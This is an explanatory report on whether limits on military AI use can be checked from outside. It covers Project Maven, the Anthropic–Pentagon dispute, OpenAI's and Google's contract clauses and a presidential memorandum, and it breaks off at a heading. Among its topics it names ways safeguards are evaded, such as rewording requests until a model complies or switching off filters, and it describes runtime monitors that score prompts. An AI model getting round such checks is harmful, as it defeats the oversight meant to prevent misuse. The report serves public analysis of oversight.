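# Accountability in military AI: can limits that no outsider can check be trusted?

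## What is a checkable limit on military AI, and who could check it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of their work, from spotting vehicles in drone footage to drafting paperwork. Governments and the companies that supply the software say this use has limits. A limit is a stated restriction on how a military may use an AI system, such as a ban on mass surveillance of a country's own residents or a requirement for a human decision before every strike. It is hard for outsiders to check whether anyone keeps to such a limit, because most of the relevant records are classified or commercially secret.

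A limit is checkable if its wording is clear enough for people to agree on what would break it, a breach would leave evidence, and someone who does not answer to the user can access that evidence. An external check is an examination by such a person, who must also be free to report an unwelcome conclusion. A limit is self-reported if only the body bound by it, or that body's supplier, vouches for it.

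### What militaries use AI for

In 2017 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) set up Project Maven to search drone and satellite footage that its analysts had no time to watch. In this kind of target detection, computer-vision models draw a box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Other tools help analyse intelligence, for instance by summarising large collections of reports. The least visible use is office work, which covers repair forecasts, supply planning and routine administration. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes such tools spreading through both office computing and operational systems.

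Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend options to a person who decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system recalculates using only the aircraft already overhead, and reports that their munition has a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance of losing the target, and decide among options the software has already shaped.

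Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, shows the scale of military AI use. Its planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that classified use of the platform rose by 89 percent from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38 percent. Daily use of the whole platform reached about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text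 that a language model processes) at one point.

These figures do not show how many of the 13,000 targets were proposed by the software, how long anyone looked at each, or how many a person rejected. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but this limit is self-reported. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he did not identify the AI systems in use. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed.

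On the first day, a US cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that outdated maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times, however, that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Klare considers the role of AI unclear. Outsiders can see the damage but not the documents that might settle the question, which the military holds.

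### Four kinds of limit and the traces they leave

Law binds a military whatever its contracts and manuals say. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. In the United States, the Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches without a warrant. An unlawful strike leaves damage that relatives and reporters can see and satellites can photograph. But the damage alone rarely shows whether the strike was unlawful, because that depends largely on what the commander knew and which precautions were feasible. The evidence for that is usually classified. Unlawful surveillance may leave no outward sign. If an analyst uses a model to search Americans' messages without authority, the only trace may be a line in a query log.

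Internal policy is a set of rules that a military writes for itself and can rewrite or waive. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A breach would show up in the files as a non-exempt weapon in service with no record of a required review or a waiver.

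Gaps are hard for outsiders to interpret. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to undergo senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still the case, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that campaigns for civil liberties. This could mean that the military had built nothing within the directive's scope, or that it read the scope narrowly. The directive's central standard is even harder to check. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but gives no guidance on what "appropriate" means or who decides, as Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*. The directive also does not cover decision-support systems, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note, so most of what Maven did in Iran would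 fall outside it.

A contract can forbid something that the law leaves open. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, and Toh and Ayoub argue that the government should need a warrant for much of this kind of information. If a contract bars mass domestic surveillance, using the supplier's model to sift such data could breach the contract even while lawyers still disagree about whether the Constitution allows it. The evidence would be the prompts and outputs, but the supplier may be unable to read them because they are stored on a classified network, a government network for secret information that is usually cut off from the internet. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, which Anthropic refused in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, this kind of breach cannot occur, because the contract forbids only what the law already forbids.

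Technical safeguards are measures that a supplier runs around its model, such as trained refusals and classifiers that flag forbidden uses. A breach is a workaround, such as a user rewording a request until the model complies or an engineer switching off a filter. Software can record both events automatically, so in principle this is the best documented of the four kinds. But a classifier flags only the uses it can detect, and somebody has to decide to keep the logs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon preserve both logs and the models' human-readable reasoning for systems that help to choose targets. That reasoning is useful to an examiner only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so they also want contracts to require this.

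### Accountability, and how it differs from blame

A trace matters only if somebody has to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, prosecution, resignation or bad publicity.

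Scholars disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow in a given case, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. He also separates accountability from transparency, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it or its author to answer questions. By this standard, Cooper's statement, made in a video to the general public, does not amount to accountability. Nor does a technical safeguard. A filter may well prevent a forbidden use, but that is a form of control and does not require anyone to explain anything to a forum.

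Checking whether a military kept a limit is a different problem from the older one of deciding whom to blame when a machine does harm, though the two are easily confused. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. Their makers and users can neither fully predict nor control them, so blaming those people seems unfair. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to weapons by asking who is responsible when an autonomous system takes part in an atrocity. Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, separates easy cases from hard ones. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians is responsible for the attack. The hard cases arise when a weapon does harm although no human intended it or acted carelessly.

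*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem further into four gaps, a division still used in, for example, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026). A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own machine-assisted decisions to one another. An active responsibility gap exists when designers and users lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. Checkable limits concern the fourth, the public accountability gap, which exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision.

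Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. That would settle whom to blame, but it would not help outsiders find out whether anyone had reviewed the targets. Conversely, a complete log might show exactly how a strike came about without showing that anyone was culpable. An officer who knowingly ignores a limit is plainly to blame, but no forum can act on the breach if it is kept secret.

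### Who could check

The table lists who could check a limit, starting with those closest to the use of the system. It describes American arrangements, though most democracies have rough equivalents.

| Checker | Answers to | Can usually start from |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | The commander | The recommendation on the screen and some of the data behind it |
| Commander | Higher command | Target files, orders, legal advice |
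| In-house tester | Pentagon leadership | Test results, mostly from before use |
| Inspector general (a department's internal investigator) | The department's head, with a duty to report to Congress | The department's records and staff |
| Supplier | Its owners, and the military as a customer | The model, plus any usage records the contract and network allow |
| Legislature and its auditors | Voters; the auditors answer to the legislature | Required reports, hearings, classified briefings |
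| Courts | The law and higher courts | Whatever the parties to a case bring before them |
| Independent oversight body | The statute that creates it | Whatever records that statute opens |
| Press and public | Nobody in government | Visible damage, leaks, released documents |

Checkers lower in the table tend to have less access but more freedom to report bad news. The operator sees the recommendation but works under orders and often under time pressure, and people in that position tend to trust the machine too much. Testers depend on the leadership for staff and authority. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A presidential memorandum of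 June 2026 made the reliability and lawfulness of military AI one of its four pillars but did not specify which office was responsible (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*).

Two checkers are difficult to classify as insiders or outsiders. An inspector general works inside the department but must report to Congress. The supplier is outside the chain of command, but the military pays it and can replace it. Checkers further outside often do not know where to look. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025), which Patel reviews, that legislators may not learn whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report. Without that information, they would not know which incidents to investigate.

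Two kinds of secrecy can keep these checkers from seeing the evidence. State classification keeps military information from anyone without a security clearance and a reason to see it. Trade secrecy lets a company withhold its models, training data and test results from competitors, and sometimes from customers. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to monitor some of the systems it buys. They cite a 2022 review in which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, found that contractors tended to leave even basic details of their algorithms out of its ethics worksheets. Because classification can hide a model's use from its supplier and trade secrecy can hide the model's details from the military, it is possible that nobody has the whole record. The "double black box" in Deeks's title refers to a slightly different pair, government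 secrecy and the opacity of AI itself. A security clearance does not help with that opacity, since even a model's developers may struggle to explain a particular output.

Information about military AI does become public, sometimes in unexpected ways. The civil rights organisation NAACP is suing Elon Musk's company xAI in an environmental case in Mississippi. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the government asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit. To show that xAI's power supply mattered to national security, the government submitted a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. According to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley stated that xAI's model Grok was already in use within Project Maven, a targeting programme.

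The checkers in the table differ in what they can see, whom they can tell, and what they can make happen. An operator may see nearly everything but be free to tell only a superior. A member of Congress may hear about a breach in a classified briefing and be unable to repeat it in public. A newspaper can publish what it knows, but it cannot compel anyone to hand over a log file. Bovens notes that auditors and ombudsmen often lack the power to correct the failures they expose, and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

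## What limits have been announced, and what do they require?

Outsiders can hold a military to a limit only if they know its wording. Neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers have published a full contract for the AI models that run on classified networks. The public has excerpts that OpenAI chose to release, phrases from Google's contract that reporters obtained, and court records from Anthropic's lawsuits. According to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, July 2026), the Pentagon has released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse of these tools.

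### How "any lawful use" became the standard term

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google added to its published AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped the list on 4 February 2025. Google didn't need anyone's permission to do this, because the list was company policy and no customer had signed it.

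Anthropic's terms with the military included a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that a customer accepts along with the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under a policy looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the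 bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers on 9 January 2026. In the AI strategy he signed that day, the Department of War (2026) committed to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

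Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each of the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law on surveillance has fallen behind the technology. AI can assemble scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which agencies may buy without a warrant, into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to power them.

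The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, agrees. It says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Whether a usage limit amounts to a veto depends on how it works. If both sides accept a rule in advance, the supplier has no role in a particular operation unless it must approve exceptions. The dispute was partly about such approvals. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, testified that Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time for permission to depart from a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operational decisions.

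On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage or subvert national security systems. As an alternative, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company announced that it would sue.

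OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, then released excerpts on 28 February and additional language on 2 March. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of seven companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic was not on the list. The Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed to Constantin that 90 percent of the department's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September (*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

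### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no hearing beforehand, and applied the label even though the company did not meet the statutory definition. The court's order also records that the government changed its reasons. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a deployed model, the government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts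 with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the challenge to the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considers authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court's full bench of judges to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

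That request was still pending on 20 November. The panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the designation remains in force under one statute, although it is unlawful under the other.

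Neither court had to decide whether the military had kept to Anthropic's two limits while using Claude. But the Washington ruling may affect the limits that suppliers offer. If the Pentagon can treat a model's possible refusal of a task as a supply-chain risk whenever it considers the task authorised, suppliers have a commercial reason not to build in such refusals.

### The OpenAI clauses, word by word

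OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines", which bar the use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The red lines are flat prohibitions, but the contract language published beneath them is more conditional.

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and leaves any exceptions to later sentences. Pentagon lawyers usually decide first whether a use is lawful, and their opinions may be classified. The clause also requires use to be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the excerpt does not name the protocols.

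The weapons clause provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids nothing unless another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 is the obvious candidate, but a lawyer could distinguish its "appropriate levels of human judgment" from human control, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The word "independently" narrows the ban further, because a model that ranks targets for an officer does not direct a weapon independently, even if the officer approves every suggestion within seconds.

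The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions, but again only where existing rules require a human decision-maker to approve them. For example, if no rule requires a person to approve a risk score, this clause does not stop the model from assigning one.

OpenAI relies on more than the wording. The Pentagon reaches the model through the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy running on the device itself. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep working after it loses its data link, but a weaker one for a weapon that stays connected, which could in principle take instructions from a remote model. OpenAI lists cloud-only deployment as part of the agreement but has not published the contract wording that requires it. It also keeps control of its own safeguards, which it calls a "safety stack", though that control does not establish how much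 the safeguards let it see.

A further sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, but it sets no standard for passing. The requirement is written on the assumption that the military will use AI in such systems, a use that a reader of the red lines might have thought was excluded.

On surveillance, the February text requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the presidential order that governs the intelligence agencies) and the Pentagon's own directives. It then forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost any official programme has some constraint, such as a stated purpose, a retention period or a supervisor's signature. The Pentagon could therefore argue that searching the records of millions of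 people under such rules was not unconstrained, even though it would be mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. "Private information" may also exclude records that the government bought from a data broker. The text bars domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it, so this provision also adds no limit beyond existing law.

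The 2 March additions are stronger. They cover domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", for which the system "shall not be intentionally used". The ban no longer depends on the surveillance being "mass" or "unconstrained", so it covers tracking a single person. A second sentence extends it to "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which closes the gap Amodei had described for data bought from brokers.

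The word "intentionally" makes the ban depend on intent. An analyst who reads many Americans' messages while searching foreign communications may not have intended to watch Americans. The second sentence similarly covers only "deliberate" tracking. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" means mainly citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Ohio would probably not be protected. The clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean only that the ban accords with those laws, or that it goes no further than they do.

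On the same day, 2 March, Michael signed a memorandum justifying the action against Anthropic. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". If OpenAI's new language forbids lawful purchases of data, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of term it was holding against Anthropic. If the Pentagon reads the language as a restatement of existing law, its positions are consistent, but OpenAI gained much less than it appears to have gained. The Pentagon has not published its reading, but OpenAI writes that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit, which fits the second reading.

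The table sets out the evidence that would reveal a breach of each clause.

| Clause | What would break it | What an outsider would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | A use that the law forbids | The task given to the model and the legal opinion approving it |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control | The model directs a weapon without the required control | Records of the engagement, the rule in force that day and any waiver |
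| No high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | The model's output takes effect without human approval | The decision file, with the name of the approver and the time of approval |
| Rigorous testing before deployment in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems | Deployment with missing or inadequate tests | The test reports and the date the system entered service |
| Compliance with privacy and intelligence law | An intelligence task handles private information unlawfully | The data used, the stated foreign intelligence purpose and the authority relied on |
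| No "unconstrained" monitoring | Monitoring without effective restrictions | The queries, the rules that governed them and any record of rejected queries |
| No domestic law enforcement beyond what the law permits | Police work that no legal exception covers | The request for help and the legal authority cited |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | Deliberate monitoring of a US person, including through bought data | The prompts, the source of the data and evidence of the user's purpose |

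OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This promise would be easier to check because an examiner could compare a list of account holders with a list of agencies, without settling questions of law or motive. It would be harder to find out whether another office had run the model on an agency's behalf. OpenAI has not published the contract wording for this promise.

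### Does the contract fix the law as it stood at signing?

Limits that refer to law and policy can weaken without anyone amending the contract, because the government can relax the directives they refer to. On the page that carries the excerpts, OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the standard for its systems.

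The published excerpts appear to specify a particular version of only one document, Directive 3000.09, which the testing sentence cites with its date, 25 January 2023. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" and the surveillance clause to "applicable DoD directives", both without dates. The National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 carry years, but these are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. Executive Order 12333 has no date attached, and a president can amend it without Congress. The word "applicable" normally refers to whatever law is in force when someone acts.

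The dated reference is also attached to the testing duty, and it does not clearly apply to the earlier sentence on human control, where a change of policy would matter more. An unpublished part of the contract may contain a general clause that freezes all these rules. If so, OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing it, without revealing anything about military operations. For now, the published text supports the company's assurance only in part.

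OpenAI notes in the same set of answers that a supplier can end the contract over a breach. It mentions no penalty, right of inspection or duty to tell the public. To end the contract, the supplier must also learn of the breach and be willing to lose a large customer.

### What the public knows about the other suppliers' terms

OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose" wording, and only Anthropic refused, according to Fortune (2026). Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, describes SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as providing models, and Amazon and Microsoft as providing computing infrastructure. Limits on how a model may answer have little effect in a contract for infrastructure.

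Google confirmed its classified deal in late April, one day after more than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company to refuse it, The Next Web reported. The full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The news site The Information reported some of the wording, which Reuters repeated but could not verify, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. The reported wording lists mass surveillance within the country and autonomous weapons as uses that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for", and it closes with an exception where there is "appropriate human oversight and control".

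The verbs in Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's "shall not" creates a duty, while Google's "is not intended for" describes a purpose and its "should not" can be read as advice. Critics told Axios that the companies' commitments rely on contract language that does not bind anyone (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). If the closing condition in Google's sentence applies to both surveillance and autonomous weapons, the terms allow domestic mass surveillance as long as someone oversees it appropriately, and the reported text does not define "appropriately". Google's description of autonomous weapons is broader than OpenAI's, however, because it includes target selection. It could therefore cover software that chooses targets and leaves the firing to something else.

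Two other reported terms weaken Google's position. The contract gives it no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. To check whether Google's filters still limited use, an outsider would need the government's requests for changes and a record of what Google altered. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the employees' letter, which warned that harmful uses in classified work "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

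The reports on xAI's deal mention "any lawful use" and no other restriction. The Pentagon used the phrase "lawful operational use" for the group announced on 1 May, according to DW. These suppliers may have negotiated further terms in private, but as far as the public can tell, the law is the only limit on their systems.

### The presidential memorandum of 5 June

Trump made the Pentagon's position government policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. It rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and the associated guidance, which included a public list of prohibited uses of AI. The policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two are about acquiring AI quickly and from many suppliers,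 and the last two contain the limits.

Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that they operate in line with law and policy. The text defines a system as controllable if someone can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That is hard to do without records, but the text does not require agencies to keep them for an outside examiner. It requires standard testing methods within 120 days, which White House officials will review before any publication.

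The same pillar requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A military has good reason to want this, since a supplier that could switch off a model mid-battle would put soldiers at risk. But safeguards are also meant to prevent some uses. OpenAI says it will run and update classifiers that help enforce its red lines. If an update blocked a task the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could call it a material modification that needed approval. The memorandum contains no exception for safeguards that enforce an agreed limit, so OpenAI may keep control of its safety stack only as long as the government approves of how OpenAI uses it.

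The accountability pillar forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". As in the contracts, surveillance is still permitted if it is lawful and an official has authorised it. Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for making sure their organisations comply, but the pillar names no independent forum, in Bovens's terms, to question them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the references to rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The law already binds the agencies, so the pillar's practical value depends largely on the reporting rules that Trump told officials to write within 90 days. A classified annex was due in the same period.

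Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. OpenAI says its contract fixes the old standard, so if an update relaxed the requirements for human involvement, the company could point to the 2023 version named in its contract. The Pentagon could reply that "Department policy" means current policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, and expected agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements.

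Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The rule extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, but its head must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The text does not define a pattern of conduct. The rule might apply to a company that repeatedly refused to loosen its filters, but it could equally apply to one that repeatedly supplied unreliable software. A supplier that suspects a breach of its limits now has to consider whether objecting could count against it.

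The memorandum gives people outside government no way to enforce it. Its final section states that it creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Presidential directives routinely include such a provision, so its presence here does not show a special intent to avoid scrutiny. Because of the provision, someone who believed an agency had used AI to spy on them could not sue for breach of the accountability pillar. They would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute, and they would first need evidence that the surveillance had happened.

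## Can the company that supplies the model see whether its limits are kept?

A supplier knows its model better than any other outsider does, and its contract may be the only document that sets a particular limit. Whether the supplier can find out how the military uses the model depends mainly on whose computers the model runs on.

### Three places to run a model

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Whoever controls the computers that run the model can record the prompts and answers, and can replace the file with a newer one.

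In a supplier-run cloud, users send prompts over a network to computers that the supplier owns or rents. Most people use ChatGPT and Claude this way. The supplier can store and filter the prompts and answers, suspend an account, or replace the model. However, some business customers negotiate for the supplier to delete their data.

When a model runs in a government-controlled classified cloud, the supplier hands over a copy, often to a contractor that builds it into a larger product. A commercial company may own the machines, but the government decides who can use them and what data may leave. The supplier's main influence comes before the handover, when it trains the model.

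A model can also run without a network connection on a device in the field, such as a drone or a laptop in a vehicle. Engineers call this edge deployment. The device keeps logs only if someone designed it to, and a drone's logs are lost if the enemy shoots it down.

| Where the model runs | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who holds the logs | Who can update the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run cloud | Customer and supplier | Supplier, for as long as the contract allows | Supplier |
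| Government-controlled classified cloud | Military and its contractors | Military and its contractors, unless the supplier has negotiated access | Supplier offers a new version, and the government decides whether to install it |
| Device in the field | The unit using the device | The device, until someone collects them | Military, during maintenance or over a data link |

Real deployments can mix these arrangements, as OpenAI's appears to.

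### Anthropic's account: no view of the prompts and no off switch

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trained for national security work. The military gets access to them through partner companies' platforms.

The most detailed description of Anthropic's access comes from a declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, gave to the California court in March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable a model during an operation. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that he also said an update needs approval from both the government and its cloud provider (Amazon Web Services,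 although he did not name it). He also said that Anthropic cannot read the prompts or other data that military users enter.

Anthropic repeated these points to the Washington appeals court in April, in a filing that AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* describes as a response to the judges' questions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that once Claude is running on a partner's platform, the company cannot operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". Anthropic engineers with security clearances may work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them.

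According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The court described Anthropic's usage policy for the military as "a purely contractual limit", which the company has no technical means of enforcing. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to watch Americans, the monitor might have given the prompt a high score, but Anthropic would not have known.

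Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, because a company without access to a model is poorly placed to sabotage it. But the account also meant admitting that Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits over which the company had risked its government business. The Pentagon had the knowledge and motive to contradict the account, yet the government did not rebut Ramasamy's evidence in the California case. In the Washington case, Michael filed a later declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic rejects the list, but that dispute is about changing a model, and the California court treated the company's inability to read military prompts as undisputed.

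A supplier in this position can still train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Trained refusals stay with the weights wherever the model runs, even on a device in the field. But the supplier does not learn when a refusal occurs, whether the task was forbidden, or whether the user got the result some other way. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the company's restrictions had obstructed an operation. He could not see the prompts, so he would have known of such a case only if somebody had told him.

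### OpenAI's account: verification from inside the network

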